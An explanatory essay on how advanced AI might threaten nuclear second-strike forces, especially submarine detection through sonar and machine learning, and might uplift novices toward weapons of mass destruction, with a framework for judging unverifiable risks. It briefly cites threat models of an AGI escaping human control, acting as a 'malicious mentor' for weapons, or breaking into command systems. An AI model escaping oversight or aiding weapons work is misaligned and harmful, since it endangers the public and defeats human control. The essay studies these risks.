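# Advanced AI, Nuclear Deterrence and Weapons Knowledge: Weighing Extreme Risks That Cannot Be Verified

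## Background on nuclear retaliation, missile submarines and advanced AI

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The threat is credible only if the attacker expects some of the victim's weapons to survive and reach their targets, so the nuclear powers have spent decades making their weapons hard to destroy. The best way they have found so far is to put them on nuclear-powered ballistic missile submarines (SSBNs), which hide in the ocean for months.

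Some analysts fear that very advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could undo this protection by letting one state find and destroy another's nuclear forces, including its submarines. Others worry that it could give small groups the knowledge to make weapons of mass destruction (WMD), meaning nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons. Neither has happened, and no test available today would settle whether either could happen.

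### Why survival counts for more than numbers

A second-strike capability is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. When two rivals both have it, each can destroy the other even after being attacked first, a condition called mutual assured destruction. It is more a situation than a policy, since a government can remain in it for decades while wishing, and sometimes trying, to get out.

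To escape retaliation, a state would need a disarming first strike (older writers call it a "splendid" first strike), which destroys or disables so much of the enemy's arsenal that the enemy cannot retaliate effectively. Such an attack is a form of counterforce, meaning that it targets the enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities.

A large arsenal does not by itself protect against this. If a country has 400 missiles with one warhead each, all at sites the enemy has mapped, and the enemy destroys 95 per cent of them, 20 warheads are left. A single British missile submarine at sea carries about 40, and all of them survive if the enemy cannot find it. Adding missiles at mapped sites mostly adds targets, and putting several warheads on each missile can make matters worse, because one hit then destroys them all.

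### How five states protect their forces

The United States and Russia each have a full triad of land-based missiles, bombers and submarines, and China is building up all three. France relies on submarines and aircraft, and Britain on submarines alone. The best public estimates of nuclear arsenals come from Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook. They estimate that the world had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, of which about 9,745 were in military stockpiles and the rest awaited dismantling. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian. They caution that governments are becoming more secretive.

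Silos are hardened underground launch tubes. An attacker can see where they are, so their owners rely on hardening, large numbers, and the option of launch on warning, which means retaliating when sensors indicate an attack but before any warhead lands. The United States has 400 Minuteman III missiles in silos, each now carrying one warhead. China has about 320 silo launchers for its DF-31B missile, and the US Department of Defense judged in 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into its three new silo fields. The department also says Chinese satellites can detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre in three to four minutes. That would probably be fast enough for China to fire before the incoming warheads arrived.

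Mobile launchers are trucks that carry a missile and can leave their garrison, so an attacker has to know each one's current location. Russia keeps some of its Yars and Topol-M missiles in silos and others on mobile launchers. China also has mobile launchers, including 28 for its DF-41, and stores most of its warheads separately from its launchers.

Bombers can take off on warning and, unlike missiles, turn back, but they are vulnerable on the ground. The United States has 65 bombers with a nuclear role, Russia around 60 and China 20, while France assigns 50 fighter aircraft to a nuclear role. Kristensen and Korda cite reported losses during 2025 as one reason outsiders cannot be sure how many Russian bombers still work.

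Missile submarines survive only by staying hidden. A nearby nuclear explosion would destroy one, but an enemy has to find it first. American, British and Chinese submarine-launched missiles can fly more than 10,000 kilometres, so the submarines carrying them can hide in a very large area of ocean. A later section considers whether AI could make that area easier to search. The figures below are Kristensen and Korda's for January 2026, and the shares are calculated from them.

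| State | Missile submarines | Missiles they can carry | Warheads assigned to them | Military stockpile | Submarine share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 | 280 | 1,895 | 3,700 | 51% |
| Russia | 13 | 208 | 928 | 4,400 | 21% |
| France | 4 | 64 | 240 | 290 | 83% |
| United Kingdom | 4 | 64 | 120 | 225 | 53% |
| China | 6 | 72 | 72 | 620 | 12% |

The British share is misleadingly low because the other 105 warheads are in storage and Britain can deliver them only by submarine. Across the five states, submarines account for about 35 per cent of stockpiled warheads.

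Far fewer warheads are at sea on a given day. Of the 1,895 American submarine warheads, only about 970 are on boats, and some of those boats are in port. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs*, eight to ten American submarines are on patrol at any time with 20 missiles each. At the usual load of four or five warheads per missile, each boat carries 80 to 100 warheads, and the boats on patrol together carry roughly a sixth to a quarter of the American stockpile. Britain promises to keep at least one boat at sea at all times and in practice keeps one, with about 40 warheads. The Department of Defense reports "near-continuous" Chinese patrols, but the claim that the boats carry nuclear warheads rests on what American officials have said in private.

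To an attacker, a submarine in port is much like a silo, a target at a known location. The number of submarines at sea therefore matters most, and Britain has one at sea. Maintenance delays have lengthened British patrols from the usual 60 or 70 days in the 1970s to between 150 and 200 days in recent years.

Missiles fired from a submarine near an enemy's coast can hit their targets much sooner than missiles fired from another continent. Submarines that guarantee one state's ability to retaliate can therefore look to its rival like weapons for a first strike.

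### The end of New START

The United States and Russia, which have the two largest nuclear arsenals, signed the New START treaty in 2010. It limited each side to 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026), on-site inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and President Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023 while promising to respect the caps. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no binding limit on either arsenal for the first time in more than fifty years.

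Now that the treaty has expired, either side can add warheads to missiles it already has. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) estimated that Russia could in theory add hundreds. The treaty's declarations, which gave outsiders official numbers to check their estimates against, have also ended. Each government now has to guess more about the other, at a time when both may be wondering how new technology is affecting the balance between them.

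No replacement is in sight. When Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen in November 2026, they reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no date for the dialogue and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has long refused three-way reductions with the United States and Russia, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than theirs.

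### Three ways to defeat a second strike

An attacker who wants to escape retaliation can destroy the other side's weapons before launch, disable the command system so that no valid order reaches them, or intercept the missiles in flight. Any disarming strike uses one or more of these methods.

The command system is called NC3, for nuclear command, control and communications. It consists of the sensors that warn of attack, the arrangements that support a leader's decision, and the links that carry a launch order to a silo, an aircraft or a submerged submarine. It does not include the missile defences that intercept incoming weapons.

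A little arithmetic shows how the three combine. Let N be the number of warheads the victim has ready, s the fraction that survives the attack, c the fraction of survivors that receive an order and launch, and i the fraction of launched warheads that the attacker intercepts. The number that arrive is

N × s × c × (1 − i).

Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads. If an attacker only destroys 90 per cent of them, 100 arrive. If the attacker also cuts off 90 per cent of the survivors from their orders and shoots down 90 per cent of those still launched, one arrives. Three capabilities that each look inadequate could together come close to a disarming strike, which is a reason to study submarine detection alongside missile defence and the disruption of communications.

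But the formula makes the attacker's prospects look better than they are, because it uses averages. Command tends to fail or hold as a whole, so a "90 per cent success" against it may mean a 90 per cent chance that no order gets out and a 10 per cent chance that every surviving weapon fires. In the example, the average is still one warhead, but the attacker faces a 10 per cent chance of ten. The calculation is also less reliable if the victim launches on warning, because missiles fired in time will have left their silos before the attacker's warheads arrive.

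### How much retaliation is enough?

Suppose an attacker really could count on removing nine tenths of the enemy's arsenal. Strategists disagree about whether that would change anything.

Many think a country would not launch a nuclear first strike if even a few of its enemy's warheads were likely to survive. Each British warhead has a yield of about 100 kilotons, several times that of the Hiroshima bomb, and it is hard to name a political goal for which a government would knowingly lose even a handful of its cities. The attacker also could not be sure of losing only a handful, because its estimate of what it can destroy has never been tested in a real attack. British practice fits this view, since relying on a single submarine on patrol with about 40 warheads makes sense only if 40 are enough. China's declared policy of keeping its nuclear forces at the minimum that national security requires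 also fits, though its hundreds of new silos fit poorly with that policy.

Others favour damage limitation, which means destroying as many enemy weapons as possible even when some will survive. They point out that deterrence may fail through accident or misjudgement, and that if it does, a hundred warheads would kill millions more people than ten. They add that a state that would suffer less can stand firmer in a crisis and make more believable promises to its allies. The United States has kept buying weapons that suit this purpose. In 2025 it completed the first production unit of the B61-13 bomb, which it intends for "certain harder and large-area military targets".

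The usual objection to damage limitation is that a rival cannot tell whether the weapons are meant to limit damage or to strike first. The rival then adds warheads or prepares to fire sooner, which again endangers the lives the policy was meant to save. Kristensen and Korda describe a version of this problem with missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads. One such missile can threaten up to ten silos, so in a crisis the other side's leaders come under pressure to launch before they lose those silos.

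The central question is whether leaders respond to the bare possibility of losing a city or to the expected scale of the loss. There is little evidence to settle it, since no two nuclear-armed states have ever fought a nuclear war and both views can explain why. The first view seems stronger in calm conditions, when the alternative to attacking is peace. It is weaker when a leader believes the other side is about to strike anyway, because he is then comparing a smaller blow with a larger one, and attacking first to limit the damage starts to look prudent.

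How worried to be about AI depends partly on how much retaliation a country must threaten to deter an attack. If a few surviving warheads are enough, AI would have to make an attack on every part of an arsenal nearly perfect before it mattered. If deterrence depends on the scale of retaliation, a tool that lets one navy find half of another's submarines is already important, and the other side may react to the mere prospect of it.

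### Artificial general intelligence and RAND's five problems

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) defines it as "human-level or superhuman-level intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks", a somewhat lower bar, since a wide variety need not be most. In late 2026, companies were selling systems that could write software and work through hard mathematics, often for long stretches without help, but could still fail in ways a competent person would not. Whether any of them counted as AGI depended on the definition. *On the Geopolitics of AGI* (Mitre and Predd) calls the threshold "unknown, potentially unknowable".

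Nuclear organisations already use AI, though only modestly as far as outsiders can tell. Kristensen and Korda assume that it mainly helps with maintenance, training and routine monitoring, not with targeting or launch decisions. The fears discussed here are about much more capable AI.

Jim Mitre is a vice president at RAND, an American policy research organisation, and he was giving evidence to the cybersecurity subcommittee of the US Senate's Armed Services Committee. His testimony drew on a paper that he had written with his colleague Joel Predd the month before. It names five problems:

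- **Wonder weapons:** AGI might suddenly give whoever has it first a decisive military capability.
- **Systemic shifts:** wide adoption of AGI might change the balance of power between states more gradually.
- **Empowered nonexperts:** AGI might act as a "malicious mentor" to people who want to make dangerous weapons.
- **Artificial entities:** an AGI might escape human control and act on its own account.
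- **Instability:** the race to build AGI might itself bring on a conflict, including pre-emptive action by a state that fears falling behind.

The wonder weapon and the empowered nonexpert are the two that matter most here. Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is a cyber capability so good at finding holes in an enemy's computer defences that it delivers a "splendid first cyber strike", after which the enemy cannot strike back by the same means. The phrase comes from nuclear strategy, but applying the idea to nuclear forces takes a further argument, because a submarine under the ice is a different kind of target from a computer network. The threat to submarines may belong as much under systemic shifts, where Mitre lists the contest between "hiders" and "finders" among the things that AGI could upset. If so, the threat might develop slowly, giving the hiders time to respond.

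Governments may also look for such a capability. In his spoken evidence, Mitre advised the United States to investigate "potential pathways to a wonder weapon" for itself, as well as to prepare for being surprised by China. A rival that hears this advice has some reason to expect the search to succeed, or at least to plan as if it might. Mitre allows for this in his testimony, noting that what states believe about AGI could come to matter as much as what it can do. Such a belief might even lead a state to sabotage a competitor's AI project.

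Mitre was more guarded about nonexperts. He told the senators that AGI might explain the particular steps that lead to a weapon and put them in context, so that more people could try to build one. He added that building a weapon of mass destruction also takes materials, equipment and the practical skill that specialists call tacit knowledge. Yet he thought these barriers to building one were falling too, partly because AI "agents", systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions, might do some of the work.

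## What makes a risk plausible but unverifiable

Mitre told the senators that the pace of progress towards AGI was uncertain, but that its arrival was "plausible" and the government should plan for it. Many arguments about extreme risks depend on that word. It also matters in regulation, where precautionary rules let governments act before the evidence is conclusive. Luján and Todt point out in *Precaution* that such rules move the dispute from how probable a harm is to whether it is plausible, and leave room for officials' own judgement.

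A risk is plausible when its mechanism is consistent with known science and each step has some support from a measurement, a working device, a past case or a calculation. This standard excludes harms that are merely conceivable, but it is still fairly low. A mechanism with six independent steps, each with a 70 per cent chance of working, can meet it and still have only about a 12 per cent chance of working overall.

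In his contribution to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon compares some arguments about AGI to Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If someone fears that AGI will break into a nuclear command system, the system's owner can disconnect it from outside networks. They might then object that AGI could brainwash the system's operators or the country's leaders, and Fearon admits that he has no answer to that. If every capability that physics allows is admissible, someone can always propose another threat, and the only rational policy would be to destroy all AGI research everywhere, by force if necessary.

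Fearon thinks we can set some loose limits. If a general chooses the direction of an attack by tossing a coin in private, even a superhuman AI cannot predict the direction before the order goes out, because it lacks the information. Of his two threats to the command system, breaking into computer networks easily meets the definition above, since people do it all the time. Reliable brainwashing by computer does not meet its first condition, because nobody has shown a way to do it.

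### Why a check can be impossible

A risk is unverifiable when the people who have to judge it cannot now determine how large it is by observation or experiment. This depends on who is judging and when, since a foreign admiral may know something that a journalist cannot find out.

Weinberg's *Science and Trans-Science* (1972) is the classic account of factual questions that scientists can ask but cannot answer. One of his examples is whether a yearly radiation dose of 150 millirems, close to what regulators then accepted, causes mutations in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, the mutation rate should rise by 0.5 per cent, and confirming that directly at the 95 per cent confidence level would take about eight billion mice. Another example is the probability of a catastrophic reactor accident. If it is one in ten million per reactor per year, measuring it would require running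 about 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years.

Weinberg's obstacle in both cases is the size of the experiment. Four other obstacles matter more for advanced AI and weapons, and secrecy is the most familiar. In 1973 the CIA concluded that Soviet anti-submarine forces fell far short of what they needed. Hackaday's *Hide Silent, Hide Deep* (2020) reports that the public copy of that assessment has several pages blacked out around its account of Soviet detection. The copy briefly mentions circumstantial evidence that some aircraft carried an infrared sensor for submarine wakes, but readers cannot tell what the evidence was. Secrets do come out, though often too late for the people who needed them. In the 1960s a panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee judged Soviet submarines "relatively noisy", with the possible exception of the newest classes, and its report is now public.

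Sometimes a decisive test exists but nobody should run it. A navy could find out whether it can follow all of a rival's missile submarines by trying, but if the rival noticed, it might well conclude that an attack was coming. A laboratory could find out whether untrained people can make a dangerous virus by asking volunteers to make one.

Some risks cannot be verified because they involve technology that does not exist yet. Researchers can study current AI systems and extrapolate, but many of the worst fears concern abilities those systems lack.

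Other events have no useful precedents. No state has ever tried to destroy another's whole nuclear force. Fearon contrasts such a strike with running a national air traffic system, which is also very complicated but which people do every day. It is also impossible to predict with much confidence how the victim's leader would respond. Weinberg doubted that social science could ever predict one person's behaviour well, and gave the example of President Kennedy having to estimate what Khrushchev would do in the Cuban crisis.

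A correspondent of the journal *Minerva*, replying to Weinberg under the same title, *Science and Trans-Science*, wanted him to separate questions that science can never answer from those it cannot answer yet. The obstacles to verifying a risk can be separated in the same way. Secrecy may end and a missing technology may be developed, but waiting does not help verify the risk of an event that has no precedents. Dangerous tests fall in between, because researchers can often find a safe substitute.

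### Improbable, unfalsifiable and uncertain

A risk can be likely even if no one can verify it. A country may have no idea whether a rival is following its submarines, and the chance could be high. A lack of evidence shows that a risk is unlikely only if evidence would probably have turned up had the risk been real. A long record of uneventful patrols is poor evidence against secret tracking, since the patrols would be about as uneventful either way.

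Unfalsifiable claims are different because no observation could count against them, even in principle. A claim that a rival navy is secretly tracking submarines could be settled by looking at that navy's plots, but outsiders cannot see them. Careless wording can turn an unverifiable claim like this into an unfalsifiable one. "AI will someday find a way to detect submarines" can never be proved wrong because it sets no deadline. It could be proved wrong if it specified a date, a range and a type of sensor.

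The economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty is easy to confuse with this one. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), Knight used "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics, as with fire insurance. He used "uncertainty" for cases where they don't know this, generally because the situation is too unusual to belong to such a group. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory faces uncertainty, since no other decision is similar enough to group with his.

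Knight asked whether anyone can measure a probability, which is a different question from whether anyone can check a claim. His manufacturer cannot measure the chance that an extension will succeed, but he can build it and see what happens. When tracking is secret, the facts already exist but outsiders cannot see them.

Some philosophers doubt that Knight's distinction makes any practical difference. According to *Introduction to the Special Issue on Climate Ethics*, Dominic Roser argues that policymakers almost always have some subjective probability and should use it, however weak its basis, if it is the best they have. Knight himself conceded that for a single isolated decision it makes no difference whether the chances are measurable. But he also noticed that people judge how far to trust their own estimates, and he thought their actions depend as much on this confidence as on the estimate.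 That seems a good reason to keep the distinction. Two officials may both put a danger at 5 per cent, but when a new report comes in, the one with long statistics behind the figure should barely change it, while the one who is guessing might reasonably go to 1 per cent or 20.

Stirling (2012), in *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience*, divides incomplete knowledge more finely. He separates how confident people are about the possible outcomes from how confident they are about the probabilities, which gives four conditions:

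- **Risk:** people are confident about both, as they might be about the failure rate of a missile after hundreds of test flights.
- **Uncertainty:** people can say what might happen but have no firm basis for probabilities. A disarming strike is mostly like this.
- **Ambiguity:** people disagree about what the outcomes are or which of them count as harm, and may go on disagreeing after the event. If a strike left ten enemy warheads, a believer in damage limitation might call it a success and someone who thinks ten warheads are plenty would call it a disaster.
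- **Ignorance:** people lack both kinds of knowledge, so the harm may be one that nobody has listed. Stirling mentions damage to the ozone layer, where the early warnings came from outside formal risk assessment.

Stirling does not mean these as objective grades of knowledge. Two people can look at the same evidence and place it differently.

### Splitting four claims into links

People can usually check some parts of a claim even if they can't check the whole. Weinberg advised answering every question that science can answer before arguing about the rest. A result supports one part of a claim only if the result would be more likely if that part were true than if it were false.

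One example is the claim that a navy can already track every rival missile submarine in secret. The navy would have to detect each boat, hold contact for weeks, do this for all the boats at once and keep the rival from noticing. Navies have followed individual submarines before, so there is some evidence that detection is possible. Tracking every boat is harder, though much less so against Britain, which usually has only one at sea. Secrecy is the main obstacle to checking the claim, whoever the rival is.

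The claim that a future AI will discover an unknown way of sensing submarines is not yet plausible in the sense defined above, because an unknown method has no steps to examine. Stirling would class it as ignorance. It could still turn out to be true, and the ozone case is a reason to watch for surprises. To make it plausible, someone has to name a physical trace, such as a wake or a magnetic disturbance, and explain how AI would pick it out. Physicists can then measure, without any AI, how quickly the trace fades with distance. This matters because better software can pull a faint signal out of noise only if the sensor recorded some of it.

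Researchers can more easily investigate whether today's models help a novice make a pathogen, because they can study existing models and real novices. They can use harmless organisms to measure uplift, which is how much AI raises people's chance of completing a harmful task above what it would be with other resources. Some of the difficulty is that "help" is ambiguous, since a model that speeds up one laboratory step has helped even if the novice fails at the next.

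Small effects are also hard to detect, as with Weinberg's mice. If AI doubled a novice's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, a trial would need more than 200,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change (at the usual 5 per cent significance level). Success in the laboratory would still not show that a novice could make and use a weapon. Fearon notes that producing an agent in quantity and spreading it is a separate problem that gives the authorities more to detect, though an agent that spread by itself would remove part of that problem.

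The remaining claim is that a state could strike all of a rival's launchers at once. Suppose the rival has 100 launchers and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the results are independent, the attacker has only about a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all. To raise that to 90 per cent, it would need a success rate of about 99.9 per cent against each launcher, and demonstrating that rate with 95 per cent confidence would take about 3,000 realistic trials without a failure. It is also doubtful that the results would be independent, since a single warning could send every mobile launcher out of its garrison.

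Weinberg described the same weakness in estimates of reactor accidents. Engineers had tested many of the components, but they could not prove that they had thought of every way the whole reactor might fail. Fearon cannot see how even AGI could reliably estimate the odds that a strike would succeed when it involves thousands of uncertain steps and cannot be realistically tested. The defender cannot verify that the attack would fail, either.

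The table lists some links that people could test now, but only a government could test several of them, and it might keep the results secret.

| Claim | Link to test | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret tracking of every submarine | The navy has enough ships, aircraft and seabed sensors | Budgets and satellite images point to a force large enough to follow every boat | The force is too small even on generous assumptions |
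| Secret tracking of every submarine | Trackers can hold a quiet boat for weeks | They do so in exercises against their own submarines | They keep losing the boat |
| An unknown way of sensing | A named trace survives at a useful distance | Independent teams measure it in different seas | It disappears into the background close to the boat |
| An unknown way of sensing | AI picks out the trace better than older methods | It finds more boats in new recordings without more false alarms | The improvement vanishes on new recordings |
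| A novice makes a pathogen | AI improves practical laboratory work | Volunteers with AI complete harmless tasks more often than volunteers with the internet alone | A large trial finds no worthwhile difference |
| A novice makes a pathogen | A novice can buy the materials | Suppliers fill authorised test orders without checking the buyer | Suppliers refuse or report them |
| Striking all launchers | The attacker can keep mobile launchers in view | It follows its own launchers in exercises despite decoys | Decoys and movement defeat it |
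| Striking all launchers | Missiles arrive accurately and together | Large salvo tests succeed repeatedly | Missiles fail or arrive too far apart |

If a necessary link fails in testing, that route to the harm is closed, at least with the technology tested, though another may remain open. Even if every tested link holds, the route can still fail at an untested one.

### Can "unverifiable" shield a claim from criticism?

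Calling a risk plausible but unverifiable could seem to excuse alarmism. Anyone who asks for evidence can be told that it is secret or that the technology doesn't exist yet, so nothing that happens can disprove the claim.

Something close to this happened in 1976, when the Director of Central Intelligence had a panel called Team B review the official estimates of Soviet strategic aims. The organisers deliberately chose members who already took a gloomier view than the intelligence agencies did. The panel's report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), faulted the estimates for relying on "hard data", meaning data collected by technical means, and for playing down Soviet programmes, including research on anti-submarine warfare. It concentrated on what the Soviet leaders were striving for, "without trying to assess their chances of success", so evidence that a Soviet programme was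 failing could hardly count against its conclusions.

The Senate Intelligence Committee later reviewed the exercise and found some of Team B's criticisms valid. Hard data can also miss what a government intends. Such a gap is a reason to look for other evidence, but it is not itself evidence of a threat.

Anyone who calls a risk unverifiable should name the mechanism, explain what prevents a check, and identify the links that people can still test. They should also say beforehand which results would lower their estimate, and lower it if those results occur. Switching to a new mechanism each time an old one fails is Fearon's Calvinball again. Doubters have the same duty, and their claim that there is no evidence is worth little if they have never said what evidence they would expect to see.

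Weinberg wrote in a later chapter for the National Academies that argument flourishes where the facts are obscure. He thought a scientist who opposes nuclear power because it spreads nuclear weapons would probably read the data on leukaemia at Nagasaki differently from a colleague with other commitments. Navies that depend on submarines and companies that sell AI have commitments too. That is a good reason to make them agree to a test before they know its result, even though doing so will not make them impartial.

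The objection succeeds against one of the four claims, the prediction of an unknown way to detect submarines. Until its supporters specify what trace of a submarine could be detected and at what range, nobody can usefully criticise the prediction, and it gives a navy no idea what to look for.

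## Can AI make submarines easier to detect?

A missile submarine is a steel vessel up to 170 metres long, so it makes some noise, distorts the Earth's magnetic field and stirs the water it passes through. AI can look for each of these traces, but most fade within a few kilometres, which better software cannot change.

### Why navies rely on sound

Salt makes seawater a good conductor of electricity, so it absorbs radio waves. A radar signal at one gigahertz loses most of its strength within a few centimetres. This is also why satellite navigation signals cannot reach a submerged submarine (Breaking Defense, 2024). Light travels further, but even in clear water very little remains after a few hundred metres.

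Low-frequency sound travels much farther. Its losses are measured in decibels (dB), where 10 dB is a factor of ten in power, 20 dB a factor of a hundred and 6 dB a factor of about four. Over a kilometre, seawater absorbs less than a hundredth of a decibel from a deep hum at 100 hertz and about one decibel from a whistle at 10,000 hertz. The hum weakens mainly because it spreads out.

Sound also bends towards water where it travels more slowly, and its speed depends on temperature, salinity and pressure. A warm layer over colder water can bend sound downwards and leave a shadow in which a submarine is hard to hear. In other conditions, sound carries much further than usual. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) simulated how sound will travel in a warmer ocean and found that detection ranges shrink in most of the areas studied.

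Crews use sound to find submarines in two ways. The first is passive sonar, which means only listening, through underwater microphones (hydrophones) mounted on a hull, towed behind a ship, dropped from an aircraft or fixed to the seabed. Most of what they hear from a submarine comes from its propeller and the machinery that turns the reactor's heat into motion. Some of this sound is spread over many frequencies (broadband), and some consists of steady tones from rotating machines (narrowband). Passive sonar gives the direction of a sound but usually only a rough idea of its distance.

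With active sonar, the searching crew sends out a pulse and listens for an echo. This works even against a silent submarine. But the submarine can hear the pulse from much further away than the searching crew can hear the echo, so its captain has time to leave.

*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) reproduces a Chinese naval study's estimates of how far away two American listening systems could detect Chinese submarines. The estimates are for the Miyako Strait, a passage about 250 kilometres wide in Japan's southern islands.

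| Listening system | Type of sound | Slow submarine | Fast submarine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Array towed behind a ship | Broadband | 1–3 km | 3–46 km |
| Array towed behind a ship | Narrowband | 1–6 km | 4–49 km |
| Long array on the seabed | Broadband | 5–52 km | 50–89 km |
| Long array on the seabed | Narrowband | 30–63 km | 52–90 km |

A missile submarine on patrol does not need to move fast, so the "slow" column is the relevant one. The spread within each entry is wide because background noise in the sea and the loss of sound as it travels both vary a great deal. Detection ranges are usually even shorter in shallow water. Nuclear submarines are now so quiet that they occasionally run into each other, as HMS Vanguard and the French Le Triomphant did in the Atlantic in 2009.

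### The passive sonar equation

Engineers estimate detection ranges with a kind of budget in decibels:

signal excess = SL − TL − (NL − DI) − DT

Signal excess is the margin by which the submarine's sound exceeds the level the system needs to detect it. By convention, a signal excess of zero means the system detects the submarine half the time. The values below are illustrative and do not describe any real submarine.

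| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SL, source level | How loud the submarine is, adjusted to a distance of one metre | 120 dB |
| TL, transmission loss | How much the sound weakens on its way to the hydrophones | Depends on distance |
| NL, noise level | The background noise at the hydrophones, in the same band of frequencies | 70 dB |
| DI, directivity index | How much of that noise the array rejects by listening in one direction | 15 dB |
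| DT, detection threshold | The ratio of signal to remaining noise that the system needs before it reports a submarine | 5 dB |

With these numbers, the system can detect the submarine if the transmission loss is at most 120 − (70 − 15) − 5 = 60 dB. In deep open water, sound spreads out as a sphere, and the loss is 20 log₁₀(r), where r is the distance in metres. The loss reaches 60 dB at 1,000 metres, which is therefore the detection range.

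If better software can recognise the submarine in a signal a quarter as strong, the detection threshold falls by 6 dB. The system can then tolerate a loss of 66 dB, and the range doubles to about 2,000 metres.

At longer distances the surface and the seabed confine the sound, so it spreads more like a cylinder. It loses only 10 dB for each tenfold increase in distance, instead of 20. If this begins at one kilometre, the same 6 dB extends the range from one kilometre to about four. In general, a gain of G decibels multiplies the range by 10^(G/20) under spherical spreading and by 10^(G/10) under cylindrical spreading. Active sonar benefits less, because the sound has to travel to the target and back. Under spherical spreading, 6 dB adds only about 40 per cent to its range.

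Making the submarine 6 dB quieter would cancel the whole improvement. Its source level would drop to 114 dB and the detection range would return to one kilometre, whichever way the sound spreads. Western navies achieved far larger reductions during the Cold War, but they may not be able to repeat them. Stefanick expects design changes over the next 20 years to shorten detection ranges only slightly, because at some point further quieting gives no useful advantage in a noisy ocean. If he is right, designers may not be able to offset every gain in processing by quieting alone.

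Ocean conditions can also cancel a gain in detection. Background noise in the deep South China Sea can differ by a factor of 100, or 20 dB, between winter and summer. Off Hainan, where China bases missile submarines, a small change in direction can alter transmission loss by 20 to 30 dB. In the Barents Sea, where Russian submarines patrol, growing ship traffic has recently added about 10 dB of noise per decade. At that rate, the added noise would offset a 6 dB software improvement in about six years.

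### The price of a false alarm

Lowering the detection threshold lets a navy's system catch fainter submarines but also makes it report more submarines that aren't there. The software has to apply this threshold thousands or millions of times an hour, nearly always to data from empty water.

A navy searching for ten submarines in ten million square kilometres of ocean might divide the area into 100,000 squares and check each one once an hour. If its system detects a submarine 90 per cent of the time and raises a false alarm in one empty square out of a thousand, it will produce about nine correct reports and 100 false alarms every hour. Fewer than one report in ten is real, and the navy has to send aircraft to find out which.

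The navy could raise the threshold until it got only one false alarm an hour. If the noise follows a bell curve, which is the simplest textbook assumption, the navy's chance of detecting each submarine would then fall from 90 per cent to about 54 per cent.

Under the same assumption, a modest improvement from AI could remove 99 false alarms out of 100. To get detection back to 90 per cent without adding false alarms, the software would only have to make a submarine stand out from the noise by about 27 per cent more than before. At sea, however, many false alarms come from things that resemble a submarine, such as a trawler, a whale or a decoy, and raising the threshold does not remove the convincing ones. False reports can also join up into false tracks, and Stefanick cites work showing that above a certain density of false reports, tracking software fails however much computing power it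 has.

Older ways to improve detection include using a longer array, which rejects more noise, and making a longer recording, which lets a steady tone build up while random noise averages out. But long arrays are awkward to tow, a moving submarine does not stay in place for a long recording, and the ocean scrambles sound so much that beyond some point extra length or time adds little.

### What machine learning can add

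Machine-learning systems learn patterns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. The most obvious way they could help detect submarines is by classifying sounds. A system trained on thousands of hours of recordings of trawlers, whales and tankers can dismiss those sounds faster and more reliably than a tired operator. It can also learn how the noise in a particular stretch of water changes with the tide, weather and shipping, and filter out more of it.

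AI could also combine data from different sensors. In the ideal case, four hydrophones that pick up the same sound against independent noise can give the same 6 dB gain as in the example above. To get this gain, engineers have to combine the raw recordings before deciding whether a submarine is there, because a weak signal may fall below the detection threshold at each hydrophone on its own. That means sending a lot of data, and underwater communication is slow.

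Under the AUKUS defence pact, Australia, Britain and the United States plan to use AI on P-8A patrol aircraft to process sound from the buoys the aircraft drop, according to Breaking Defense. If AI lets a crew monitor more buoys at once, the crew can search more water, even if each buoy's range stays the same.

Software cannot recover a signal that the hydrophone did not record, and noise limits how reliably it can detect one that was recorded. In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that there is a best possible test for choosing between two fully specified hypotheses, such as "noise alone" and "noise plus this signal", at any given rate of false alarms. AI cannot beat that test, and conventional processing already comes close to it for a steady tone in simple noise, so AI can add little there. It has more room to improve detection where the noise is complicated and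 engineers have described it badly, as in a busy shallow sea.

Published results are consistent with this. According to the reviews that Stefanick draws on, neural networks (the kind of machine learning behind most recent progress in AI) do best when engineers combine them with ocean physics and conventional signal processing. With enough training data, they can beat older classifiers at particular tasks. They still perform worse as the signal gets weaker relative to the noise, and nobody has shown comprehensively how well they perform when conditions change from place to place.

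A lack of data may be the larger problem. A system that recognises cats can be trained on millions of pictures, but a navy trying to recognise a rival's newest missile submarine, moving slowly at patrol depth, may have few recordings or none. The navy can simulate more, but the system then learns any mistakes in the simulation. The submarine's owner has plenty of recordings of its own boat, and can use AI to find and remove the sounds that make it detectable.

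### Magnetic and quantum sensors

Aircraft have long carried magnetometers to search for the distortion that a steel hull makes in the Earth's magnetic field. Water does not block this distortion, but it weakens with the cube of distance, so at twice the distance it is an eighth as strong. Magnetometers can detect a typical submarine at about 1,000 metres.

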